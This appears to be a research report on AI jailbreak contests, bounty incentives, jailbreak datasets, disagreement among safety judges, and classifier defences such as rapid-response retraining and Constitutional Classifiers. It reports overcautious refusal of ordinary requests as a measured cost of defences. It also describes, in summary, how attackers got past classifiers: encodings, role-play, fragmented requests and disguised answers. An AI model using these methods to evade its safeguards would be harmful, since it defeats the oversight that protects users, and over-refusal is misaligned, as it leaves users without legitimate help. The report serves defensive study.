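Gray Swan's agent competition paid an average of less than $3 in prize money per successful attack, and the later contest paid about $4.60. The best contestants earn more than these averages suggest, but a company bug bounty can pay thousands of dollars for one universal jailbreak. Someone who enters that jailbreak in a contest first could lose the chance at the bounty, because the companies might fix the weakness.

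Suppose a contestant expects to win $300 with a new attack and sees a 10% chance of selling it to a bounty programme for $5,000. The bounty is worth $500 on average, so the contestant has a financial reason to keep the attack out of the contest. Nobody knows how often this happens, because withheld attacks leave no record. Researchers therefore can't tell from a contest's data whether contestants have run out of strong attacks or have stopped submitting them.

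Organisers can discourage waiting by offering bonuses that participants risk losing to someone faster. The agent competition paid extra for speed and for being the first to break a model, and LLMail-Inject gave more points to teams that solved a challenge early. Larger prizes also help. Gray Swan's *Latest News* announced a $300,000 challenge in October 2026, its largest prize pool so far.

People who want a reputation for finding jailbreaks have a reason to disclose them, because they get credit only once others know about the attack. Gray Swan's *Proving Ground* offers new challenges every week and promises contestants a public record that can lead to paid security work. Such a record may matter more than cash to beginners, particularly because Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33* rules withhold winnings until they exceed $100 and carry smaller sums over to later contests. None of these rewards will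 attract someone who plans to use a jailbreak for a serious crime.

### Did training on the attacks help?

Some early evidence comes from Anthropic's experiment, in which Ganguli and colleagues used the workers' choices between pairs of answers to train a model that scores how harmless an answer is. They then had a chatbot write 16 answers to each message and show the attacker only the two with the best scores. This chatbot was the hardest of the four kinds to attack at every model size. The scoring model worked much like a safety classifier on a model's output, but it chose among answers instead of blocking them. The researchers suspect that much of the improvement came from evasive answers, which would also frustrate people with legitimate questions.

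LLMail-Inject is a closer test because Microsoft updated some of the defences after the first phase. Abdelnabi and colleagues later ran the old and new defences on the attacks from both phases that had made the assistant use the sending tool.

| Defence | Caught in phase 1 | Caught in phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier, original | 60.4% | 42.5% |
| Text classifier, updated | 67.8% | 48.7% |
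| TaskTracker with the Phi-3 model | 76.1% | 89.6% |
| TaskTracker with the newer Phi-4 model | 88.1% | 99.8% |
| Language model as detector | 99.4% | 96.5% |

The phase 2 column is the fairer test of the text classifier, since the updated version may have been trained on phase 1 attacks. In phase 2, the updated version caught 6.2 percentage points more of the attacks than the original did. This could understate the improvement, because phase 2 contestants were trying to get past the updated version. But the paper doesn't separate the effect of the contest data from other changes to the classifier, so the data may account for only part of the gain.

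TaskTracker, a linear probe that looks for signs that outside text has changed what a model is doing, improved more than the text classifier did. The gain apparently came from a newer underlying model, not from new training examples. None of these detectors had false positives on a set of synthetic emails, but such a set is a weak substitute for real mail. Microsoft had calibrated the defences on 300 synthetic emails, and a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages would have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on a set that size.

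No submission in phase 2 succeeded against GPT-4o-mini, the stronger of the two target models, with every defence switched on. By then Microsoft had also added the blocklist, rewritten the instructions to the models and begun removing special characters from the emails. Abdelnabi and colleagues say they can't determine how much each change contributed.

Gandalf's records keep each player's prompts in order, so Pfister and colleagues could use them, without any retraining, to test a rule that ends a session after three suspicious messages. They couldn't have tested it on a corpus of isolated prompts. With all the defences combined, the rule stopped 75% of the attacks that had got past every separate check, but it also cut off some legitimate users.

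## Merging open jailbreak collections whose labels disagree

Dozens of research teams have released jailbreak collections in addition to those from contests, and anyone who wants a shared corpus could start by merging them. In *SoK*, Hong, Feng and colleagues (2025) merged existing collections into JailbreakDB, which they released in October 2025 and describe as the largest public jailbreak dataset. It has 445,752 jailbreak prompts and 1,094,122 harmless ones. Labels are harder to merge than texts because judges often disagree about the same text and sometimes answer different questions.

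### How Hong and colleagues built JailbreakDB

Hong and colleagues went through 130 papers on jailbreaking and gathered the prompts that other researchers had released. They removed duplicates and arranged the rest in a table with five columns:

- *System prompt*: the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message.
- *User prompt*: the message itself.
- *Jailbreak*: 1 for a jailbreak attempt, 0 for a harmless prompt.
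- *Source*: a name for where the prompt came from.
- *Tactic*: 1 if the prompt uses a technique for getting past safeguards, 0 if it makes a harmful request plainly.

A plain request for bomb-making instructions has a 1 in the jailbreak column, although it doesn't try to get past any safeguards. The 445,752 "jailbreaks" therefore include ordinary harmful requests. A safety classifier needs to learn both these and disguised requests, but a researcher testing how well it handles the disguised ones has to select the rows where *tactic* is 1.

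The labels in JailbreakDB mostly depend on where a prompt came from. Hong and colleagues describe collecting, organising and deduplicating the prompts, but not relabelling them. If a source presented its prompts as attacks, they count as attacks, so any mistakes in the source carry over.

The source column helps users trace such mistakes, although its names can be misleading. Three of the sources, GBDA, UAT and AutoPrompt, are named after attack methods, but their prompts match test cases released with HarmBench, a jailbreak benchmark. The AutoPrompt rows come from an old version of the attack program that HarmBench's developers later fixed. Hong and colleagues explain this in an appendix, which people who download only the table may never see.

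### What the half-million prompts consist of

Four of the 48 jailbreak sources supply 81% of the prompts.

| Source | Jailbreak prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 134,778 | 30% |
| ReNeLLM | 125,494 | 28% |
| FuzzLLM | 62,136 | 14% |
| TrickLLM | 40,245 | 9% |
| The other 44 sources | 83,099 | 19% |

ReNeLLM and FuzzLLM are programs that generate attacks, so the number of prompts from each depends largely on how long somebody ran it. Another source, MasterKey, supplies only three prompts. The collection is very large, but it lacks most of the attacks that people wrote in contests because its sources don't include HackAPrompt, Tensor Trust, Gandalf or LLMail-Inject.

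Removing duplicates eliminates exact copies. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) compiled 100 harmful requests, 45 of them from earlier collections. JailbreakDB attributes only 55 jailbreak rows to JailbreakBench, presumably because it already contained the other 45. But if the same request appears in 500 different wrappings, removing duplicates leaves all 500 rows in place.

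Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) wrapped each of 125 harmful requests in 912 strategies from WildJailbreak, which produced 114,000 prompts. Six language models then voted on what kind of cyberattack each request involved, but they saw only the plain requests. Each result became the label for all 912 prompts made from that request, so one wrong result would mislabel all of them.

Reuse can also make labels look better supported than they are. Röttger and colleagues reviewed 59 safety datasets from 2024 and found that 34 took some or all of their entries from older datasets, compared with 10 of 43 from 2023. If two datasets inherited a label from the same parent, their agreement is not independent evidence that the label is correct. The same is true when two antivirus engines that share a supplier agree about a file.

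The imbalance between sources can distort test results. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of the attacks from each of the four largest sources and 50% of those from each of the other 44. It catches 87% of attacks overall, but if every source counts equally, the average is (4 × 95 + 44 × 50) ÷ 48, or 54%. Hong and colleagues recommend sampling as evenly as possible across sources and reporting both the result for each source and this unweighted average. A weakness of the average is that MasterKey's three prompts count as much as WildJailbreak's 134,778.

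The harmless prompts are even more lopsided. Two collections, one of general instructions and one of coding questions, supply 62% of them, and another 36,596 are mathematics problems. A classifier can learn to label these as harmless without learning to distinguish an attack from a harmless question on the same subject. JailbreakBench contributes 100 harmless prompts that are much more useful for learning that distinction, because each matches the topic of a harmful one. For example, one harmful prompt asks for a plan for a fake charity, and its harmless counterpart asks about businesses that have illegally used donations. WildJailbreak also includes harmless prompts written to resemble attacks.

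### Prompts from forums and chat logs

For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023, and classed 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. They searched three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. JailbreakDB contains 1,398 jailbreaks from this study, about 0.3% of its total.

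Most of the labels came from the people who posted the prompts. On FlowGPT, the largest source, a prompt counted as a jailbreak if it had the tag "jailbreak", and 405 of 8,754 prompts did. On another website, the word had to appear in the title, description or prompt. Shen and colleagues treated everything on a site called JailbreakChat as a jailbreak. A jailbreak posted without the tag could end up among the regular prompts, and a classifier trained on those prompts would learn to let it through.

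To check the labels, three people independently classified 200 jailbreaks and 200 regular prompts. Their agreement was almost perfect, at 0.925, which is good evidence that people can recognise a jailbreak. However, this figure measures only their agreement with one another, not with the tags.

The collection also preserves material that might otherwise have disappeared. JailbreakChat stopped updating after May 2023, and Chao and colleagues mention that crowdsourced jailbreak websites have gone offline. Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 632 did so only once, and 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days.

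Many of these jailbreaks soon stopped working. When Shen and colleagues tested them on the version of ChatGPT released on 6 November 2023, about 71% succeeded less than a tenth of the time. Labels identifying the prompts as attempted attacks stayed correct, but labels recording whether they worked would have been out of date for most of them within a year. Anyone using the second kind of label would need to know which version of ChatGPT it referred to.

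WildJailbreak also began with logs of real users' conversations with chatbots. Its makers clustered thousands of real jailbreaks and, as Hossain and colleagues report, built a corpus of 262,000 items, so most of it must be generated variations on what users did. The variations give a classifier many more examples of known methods, but they can't include a method that no user in the logs had tried and no model generated.

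WildGuard is a safety classifier whose training data included prompts from real users. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), it predicts three things separately: whether the user's request is malicious, whether the model's response is harmful, and whether the model refused. JailbreakDB labels only the prompts, so it can't supply training examples for the last two.

### Six judges and three experts

Chao and colleagues needed an automatic judge for their benchmark, so they tested six candidates on 300 pairs of prompts and answers. Of these pairs, 200 came from jailbreak attempts and 100 were harmless exchanges that resembled harmful ones. Three experts labelled the jailbreak attempts and agreed about 95% of the time. Their majority vote served as the correct label.

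| Judge | Agreement with the experts | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 5.5% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 9.1% | 10.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 10.9% | 13.2% |
| HarmBench | 78.3% | 12.7% | 26.8% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 60.9% | 9.0% |
| Search for refusal phrases | 56.0% | 9.1% | 64.2% |

Llama-3-70B and GPT-4 are general language models given instructions for judging, while the two Llama Guards are safety classifiers from Meta. The phrase search counts an attack as successful unless the answer contains words such as "I'm sorry". The percentages imply that 110 of the 300 answers were harmful and that Llama Guard judged 67 of those harmless. A corpus that used its verdicts as labels would have mislabeled most of the harmful answers. Chao and colleagues chose Llama-3-70B over GPT-4, which was about as accurate, because anyone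 can download it and use the same version later.

In *JailbreakEval*, Ran, Liu and colleagues (2024) got a very different ranking when they ran 21 automatic judges on 50 labelled attempts from JailbreakBench, all made with one attack method on one model. The judges' accuracy ranged from 38% to 90%. Llama Guard was the most accurate and Llama Guard 2 reached only 70%, reversing their earlier order. Fifty items is a small sample, and the two teams may have given the classifiers different instructions. Still, a judge that does well on one kind of attack may not do well on another.

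Ran and colleagues also tried a vote that combined Llama Guard with several less accurate judges. The vote caught all 31 successful attacks but wrongly labeled 12 of the 19 failures as successes, for an accuracy of 76%. Llama Guard alone missed two successes and mislabeled three failures. Adding the weaker judges reduced accuracy, but a vote that catches every successful attack could still be useful for choosing which answers people should review.

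Voting did better in a study of how chatbots respond to users with signs of psychosis, but it still didn't beat the best judge. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three AI judges with a consensus of human raters. Agreement with that consensus was 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen, 0.56 for Kimi and 0.74 for the majority vote of the three. A vote is a reasonable choice when the best judge isn't known in advance.

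### How much newer classifiers disagree

The figures for agreement in that study are values of Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one label is far more common than the other. *MUSE* (2026) compared WildGuard with an AI judge on 1,175 answers to direct requests. They agreed on 98.3%, but kappa was only 0.65. Chance agreement was therefore about 95%, because nearly all the answers were harmless and two judges that label almost everything harmless will rarely disagree. In attacks spread over several turns, the two agreed on only 62.1% of 290 answers, and kappa was 0.28.

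Classifiers can flag similar shares of answers and still disagree about which ones. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) used three safety classifiers to label the same answers from models that consult documents before responding. Llama Guard flagged 14%, ShieldGemma 17% and WildGuard 20%. Kappa was 0.66 between Llama Guard and WildGuard, but only 0.47 or 0.48 between ShieldGemma and either of the others. If the flag rates and kappas are averages over the same answers, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma both flagged only about four in ten of the answers that either flagged.

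Classifiers sometimes disagree widely even on the overall attack success rate. *MultiBreak* (2026) measured this rate with two recent classifiers, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard, and their results differed by about 30% for two of the target models.

Disagreement between labels matters less when the goal is only to rank models. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) compared two ways of judging attacks on 79 models, a keyword search and a language model. The keyword search counted more attacks as successful, but both ranked the models in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.87. Similar rankings aren't enough for training a safety classifier, which requires the right label for each text. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found that even judges of the same style disagree on many individual answers, and warns against treating any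 one judge's success rate as the truth.

### Four causes of disagreement

Some labels disagree because one is simply wrong. When *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) used Llama Guard 3 to judge 5,040 model outputs, the classifier labeled 45% of the empty responses unsafe. An empty response can't contain anything harmful, so the classifier was presumably judging the user's request instead. These mistakes are the easiest to resolve, because a fixed rule or a person can correct them without dispute.

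AI companies also forbid different uses. Shen and colleagues took their test questions from the 13 categories of use that OpenAI prohibited at the time, which included political lobbying and legal opinions. Jailbreaks succeeded most often in these two categories, at 86% and 79%. A company that lets its model discuss the law would find many of the legal answers acceptable. Chao and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies may disagree about whether a model should refuse some of the paper's "harmless" requests.

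Training can fix a policy in a classifier so firmly that instructions don't override it. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky to two related models, the general-purpose Llama 4 and a Llama Guard classifier. Llama 4 followed the policy on rude posts, but Llama Guard often labeled insults and nudity safe, even though the policy explicitly covered them. These errors are what one would expect from a classifier trained to look for more serious harm. A corpus therefore has to record both the policy a classifier learned in training and any policy in its instructions.

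Judges may also be measuring different things. Hong and colleagues showed this by running the HarmBench classifier twice on about 400 saved outputs. The classifier reads each output together with a description of the harmful behaviour. When the description was the full text of the attack, it marked between 83% and 94% of the outputs as harmful, depending on which model had helped to write the attack. When the description was the original harmful request, it marked between 3% and 18%. Another judge, which read only the output, marked between 27% and 61%.

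None of these is obviously the right way to ask. A classifier shown the attack prompt may label an output harmful because of that prompt, while one shown only the original request may miss an answer to a disguised version of it. The choice can even reverse a conclusion about whether a defence works. The defence RPO raised the attack success rate by 3.2 percentage points when measured by the judge that read only the output, but lowered it by 2.0 points when measured by a search for refusal phrases.

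Partial answers also lead to conflicting labels. In *MUSE*, the AI judge counted 35% of the multi-turn answers as full compliance and 69% as at least partial compliance. WildGuard flagged 59%. Its agreement with the judge rose from 62% to 78% when partial compliance counted as harmful. Most of the remaining disagreements involved partial answers written as fiction or role-play.

An AI judge's accuracy also depends on how difficult the question is, so a single accuracy figure can hide large differences between questions. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), researchers checked one AI judge's verdicts on deliberately difficult examples. They agreed with it 91% of the time on whether a response was unsafe, but only 79% of the time on whether a model had refused a harmless request.

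Finally, careful people who understand the same question can disagree about what is acceptable. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025), human raters agreed with one another on 75% of answers and with Llama Guard on 78%. Agreement of 78% is modest when the raters themselves often disagree, although the paper treats it as evidence that Llama Guard is reliable. The raters and Llama Guard agreed well about weapons and cybercrime, and less well about misinformation, where people's views are more likely to differ.

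Insults cause similar disagreement. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) reports that human moderators agreed with one another about whether a post was rude 83% to 92% of the time. AI models agreed with Bluesky's own moderators 84% to 91% of the time. Once AI models agree with people as often as people agree with one another, a better model may not help much. Some of the human disagreement is probably due to carelessness, which could be measured by asking the same people again a month later.

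If the disagreement is real, a majority vote discards useful information. Suppose three of ten raters call an answer harmful. A majority vote labels it harmless, and training pushes its score towards 0. The company could instead include all ten votes in training, which makes the penalty for a score of *p*

−3 ln *p* − 7 ln(1 − *p*)

If three of ten raters object to an example, the training loss is lowest at *p* = 0.3, so the classifier learns to predict the share of raters who would object. A cautious company could block anything with a score above 0.2, and a permissive one could set its cut-off at 0.6. This works only if all ten raters were answering the same question under the same policy. If four of them were judging the prompt and six the answer, 0.3 wouldn't be the share who objected to either one.

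### One prompt and three judges

Suppose somebody asks a model for a scene from a play in which a con artist emails a victim, and wants the email in full. Three companies contribute judges to a shared corpus. Judge A decides whether the prompt tries to get past safeguards, Judge B whether the model wrote a scam email that would work, and Judge C whether the answer breaks the policy of Judge C's company.

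In March, model M1 writes the scene but keeps the scam email vague. Company C's policy bans scam emails even in fiction. By September, a newer model, M2, writes a convincing email, and company C has changed its policy to allow fraud in fiction.

| Judge | March: M1's answer, C's old policy | September: M2's answer, C's new policy |
|---|---|---|
| A: attempted attack? | Yes | Yes |
| B: usable scam email? | No | Yes |
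| C: policy violation? | Yes | No |
| Total "yes" votes | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

With a threshold of two votes, the corpus labels the prompt harmful both times, even though two of the three votes changed for unrelated reasons and the answer became more dangerous. Anyone who sees only the label would miss these changes.

Dates alone would show the changes but not the reasons for them. Judge B would seem to have contradicted itself about the same prompt if the target models weren't named, and judge C would seem to have missed a more harmful answer than the one it flagged in March if the policies weren't recorded. The Dawid–Skene method could then underestimate the accuracy of both judges, as it could for a vendor that chooses not to flag adware.

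If the corpus stores each vote with its date, question, policy and target model, companies can choose the votes they need. A company training a prompt classifier would use A's, while one training an output classifier would use B's and pair the "no" with M1's answer and the "yes" with M2's. A company that still bans scam emails in fiction could use C's vote from March, but it would have to judge M2's answer again under its own policy. The corpus therefore also needs to link each vote to the exact answer, even if some members can't access the text.

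Hong and colleagues have already published something close to this in PromptSecurity-Eval, a dataset they keep separate from JailbreakDB. It covers 100 harmful requests, with 166,200 answers from 11 models under different attacks and defences. Each record includes the target model, the settings, the answer and the verdicts of three automatic judges. The dataset has no human labels yet, so where the judges disagree, users can't tell which verdict people would have supported.

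## What a few shared attacks are worth to a defender

One example of a new type of jailbreak can be enough to block most later attempts of that type. Peng, Michael and colleagues showed this in *Rapid Response* (2024) by having a language model write hundreds of variants of each example and training a safety classifier on them. Anthropic trains its classifiers mostly on texts that models write from a list of rules. Both methods still need people to discover new types of attack, but not to collect thousands of examples of each.

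### One example and a thousand variants

Attackers had publicly broken even strong new defences within hours of release, so Peng and colleagues tested how well a company could recover after an attack instead of how well it could prevent one. The experiment had five steps:

1. They chose six types of jailbreak, including requests written in code and conversations that move gradually towards a forbidden topic.
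2. They gave the defender between one and 25 successful examples of each type.
3. A language model summarised the method behind each example and wrote new attacks in the same style for other harmful requests, with about 1,000 attempts per type.
4. They trained Llama Guard 2 on these attacks and an equal number of harmless prompts.
5. They attacked again with new harmful requests, using both the original methods and altered versions that the classifier had never seen.

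The altered versions imitate the changes an attacker would make after a jailbreak stops working, such as switching to a different code. Retraining on one example of each type cut the success rate of the original methods by 99.6% and that of the altered versions by 93.6%, on average across three guarded models. A success rate of 60% would therefore fall to about 0.2% for the original methods and about 4% for the altered versions.

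Most of the benefit came from the variants. With one example of each type and no variants, 12% of all test attacks succeeded, compared with about 1.3% with the full set of variants. Peng and colleagues had repeated the single examples until both training sets were the same size, so the improvement came from variety, not volume. A corpus full of exact copies would presumably help as little as the repeated examples did.

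Some of the variants no longer contained the harmful request. One kept the rest of the jailbreak but asked for help building an emergency warning device. It belongs in the training set as an attack if the company wants to block every attempt to get past its safeguards, but not if it wants to block only harmful requests.

Peng and colleagues also tried four methods that didn't retrain the classifier. One, a filter made of text patterns, worked nearly as well as retraining against the original attacks but much less well against altered ones, much as antivirus signatures can miss modified malware. All five methods made the system refuse more harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of messages to ChatGPT. Retraining raised refusals the least, but that may be partly because its harmless training prompts also came from WildChat. A company whose users ask different questions, about chemistry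 for example, might see a larger increase.

The researchers wrote the altered attacks themselves, and nobody who knew how the retrained classifier worked tried to beat it. Still, the results weaken the case for leaving jailbreaks unreported. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

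### Training on written rules

Anthropic's method in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) begins with a "constitution" rather than with attacks. The constitution lists what a classifier should block and what it should allow. In the paper's example for chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry.

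A model without safety training writes requests for every category and then answers them. Other programs translate and paraphrase these texts or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also generates more attacks from descriptions of known techniques. Anthropic adds ordinary harmless requests and trains two classifiers, one for prompts and one for answers.

This avoids several problems of collected data. Each text comes with a label, because the model wrote it from a known list. The same process produces harmless lookalikes, which contests rarely collect. Anthropic can also respond to a new danger by editing the rules. Other developers now work in a similar way. For *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), 74 open models wrote harmful examples paired with harmless lookalikes.

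Sharma and colleagues also had a reason to doubt the usefulness of collected attacks. In early experiments, they trained a model not to repeat its failures on successful attacks, but what it learned didn't reliably carry over to new settings, such as from ordinary text to computer code. However, they were training the guarded model itself, and Peng and colleagues got better results with a separate classifier.

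The generated examples also owe a lot to the public. People had already invented and published the jailbreak styles that Anthropic's programs imitate.

### Two tests by human attackers

Anthropic first offered invited attackers up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that could make a guarded prototype answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending more than 3,000 hours in total. They submitted 113 reports, but none described a jailbreak that drew out answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which was too much for Anthropic to sell it as a product.

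An improved version was far more practical. On generated attacks that used methods absent from its training data, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

For a week in February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a model guarded by its classifiers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people took part, working for about 3,700 hours in total across more than 300,000 chat interactions. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

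The most successful methods included codes, role-play and disguised wording. These were all familiar types of attack, so the winners had probably found versions that the generated examples didn't cover. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have retrained them after the first success. Attackers in the test also learned immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, but a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out.

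The software developer Simon Willison wrote during the test that he was disappointed by the focus on universal jailbreaks, since a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps. In their simplified model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each step, so the chance of getting ten such answers is 0.6 to the tenth power, or 0.6%. This assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, and that the attacker needs help with all of them. Someone who already knows nine of the steps needs only one answer, so Willison's objection is a good one when the attacker is skilled.

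### The 2026 successor

Further attacks exposed two weaknesses in the design. Attackers could scatter pieces of a harmful request through a longer text, or get the model to disguise its answer to look harmless to a classifier that hadn't seen the prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. They then reduced the computation it needed, in two stages, and tested each version with paid attackers. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

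| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Per million attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Linear probe, then a larger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

In the final system, a linear probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the larger classifier. The system uses about one fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier alone. It refuses 0.05% of requests, or 500 in a million. No attacker in the paid programme found a jailbreak that got all eight questions answered in half the detail, although expert testers outside the programme had found universal jailbreaks in the system's previous version.

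Attackers found one high-risk jailbreak in the final version, but that doesn't show it is the strongest, because at the previous version's rate they would have found only 1.7 on average in the same number of attempts. The evidence of improvement over the original design is more convincing. The three newer systems together had eight high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the original design's rate. Some of the questions and rewards changed between tests, so the comparison isn't exact.

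Cunningham and colleagues built the exchange classifier without special training data, by letting their standard prompt classifier read the answer too. If an answer makes no sense without its prompt, more examples won't help a classifier that sees only the answer. The attackers therefore helped mainly by revealing a fault in the design. A shared corpus should include notes on how attacks got through, because the notes may reveal faults that retraining can't fix.

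Cunningham and colleagues also used human attacks for testing, comparing classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges written by people. They excluded anyone whose exchanges Anthropic had used for training, which implies that the training data included some human attacks and that even Anthropic doesn't rely entirely on generated examples.

### Classifiers on unfamiliar prompts

Attacks that developers haven't seen are valuable for testing because classifiers can do well on familiar ones without learning much about harm. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 newly written ones, which mostly presented harmful requests as business or research. Several classifiers were much less accurate on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the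 public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

These figures exaggerate some of the drops in accuracy. Harmless prompts made up 38% of the public set but only 7% of the new one, so a classifier that let everything through would score 38% on the first and 7% on the second without changing its behaviour. Young's totals also give the approximate share of harmful prompts that each classifier caught. The figures for the new prompts are ranges because the totals don't separate out the ten harmless ones.

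| Classifier | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 90% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | about 84% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | about 50% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | 19–27% |

Llama Guard 3 caught about the same share of harmful prompts in both sets, so the mix of prompts explains nearly all of its fall. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard really did much worse on the new prompts. Their developers may have trained them on the public ones, but Young acknowledges that the results can't prove this.

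The new prompts may also be harder or less clearly harmful. One example in the paper asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which many companies would want their model to answer. With only 145 new prompts, all written for the study, the size of the drop is uncertain. But a high score on public jailbreaks is still weak evidence that a classifier will catch new ones.

### General models as classifiers

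A company could also ask a general model whether a request is harmful instead of using a specialised classifier. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared six general models with five specialised products on 990 plain prompts and more than 5,000 disguised ones. The title refers to the idea that general methods with more computing power eventually beat specialised ones.

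| System | Type | Plain harmful requests caught | Disguised harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | General | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | General | 76.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% |
| NeMo | Specialised | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| Lakera | Specialised | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
| Prompt Guard | Specialised | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% |
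| LLM Guard | Specialised | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |

The paper's summary table swaps the headings for plain and disguised requests, apparently by mistake, since the results for each type of harm match the order above.

LLM Guard caught most of the disguised requests and almost none of the plain ones, so it was probably detecting the disguises rather than the harm. A tool built only to detect jailbreaks is meant to do this. But LLM Guard and Prompt Guard also missed requests written in simple codes, which suggests they had learned to detect only particular disguises. Training such a product on a larger collection of familiar jailbreaks might only add to the disguises it detects.

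The general models were not ready to replace trained classifiers either. GPT-4's false-positive rate of 1.5% would be too high for many deployments. GPT-4 had also done the first round of labelling, which could have biased the results in its favour, although people reviewed the harmful and borderline prompts. The systems are now old, and the test covered only single prompts.

In a closer comparison, Sharma and colleagues tested their trained classifiers, built on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, against the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet guided only by instructions or a few examples. The trained classifiers blocked more attacks, added fewer refusals and cost less to run. The best choice is therefore probably to give a capable general model extra training, which still requires good examples.

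### How fast old attacks lose value

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) examines how a classifier gets worse as attackers change their methods. It uses 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. A classifier trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later, so the old examples had kept most of their value for defence. Most of the forum jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected stopped working on ChatGPT within about a year, so a jailbreak seems to lose its value to attackers much faster than to defenders.

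Piet and colleagues then retrained the classifier every week on new prompts, using its own predictions as labels. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this raised the share of jailbreaks caught from 95.8% to 99.7%, and human labels did no better. A company with plenty of traffic can therefore keep up with gradual changes without outside help. The method fails when a completely new type of attack appears, because the classifier labels it harmless and then learns from that mistake. One correctly labelled example from another company could prevent this.

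Real attacks probably change faster than these did. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from 76 prompts, which the researchers sampled repeatedly according to their popularity and combined with different harmful requests, so the later months repeated many prompts from earlier months. The researchers also assumed that attackers weren't trying to evade the classifier. In Microsoft's email contest, where attackers were trying to, the original text classifier caught a clearly smaller share of attacks in the second phase.

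Attackers can also reuse old techniques in new combinations. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. A corpus should therefore keep its old attacks, and companies could generate combinations of them before attackers do.

### Size, novelty and speed

Much of a large collection may be useless for a given purpose. Piet and colleagues checked 2,674 supposed jailbreaks from Shen and colleagues' collection and found only 938 that would work with any harmful request. The rest were mostly single-purpose role-plays, along with some harmless prompts.

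Small classifiers also stop improving early. Checkervarty (2026) trained probes on 10 to 590 generated conversations in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*. Probes for harmful replies were nearly as good with 80 examples as with 590. About seven examples of a single kind of conversation typically gave half of the possible improvement on that kind.

How many kinds of example a probe needed depended on the task. For harmful replies, training without one kind still gave about 90% of the improvement on that kind. For judging whether a model had followed an instruction, it gave only about two thirds. These conversations weren't jailbreaks, but some classifiers do poorly on unfamiliar disguises, which suggests that jailbreaks are closer to the instruction-following case. If so, a few examples of a new type would improve a corpus more than thousands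 of a familiar one.

More training data still helps larger classifiers. Sharma and colleagues found that theirs kept improving as they added data and more ways of transforming it. But a company with an example to work from can generate that extra data itself, which is easier than coming up with a type of attack that nobody has thought of.

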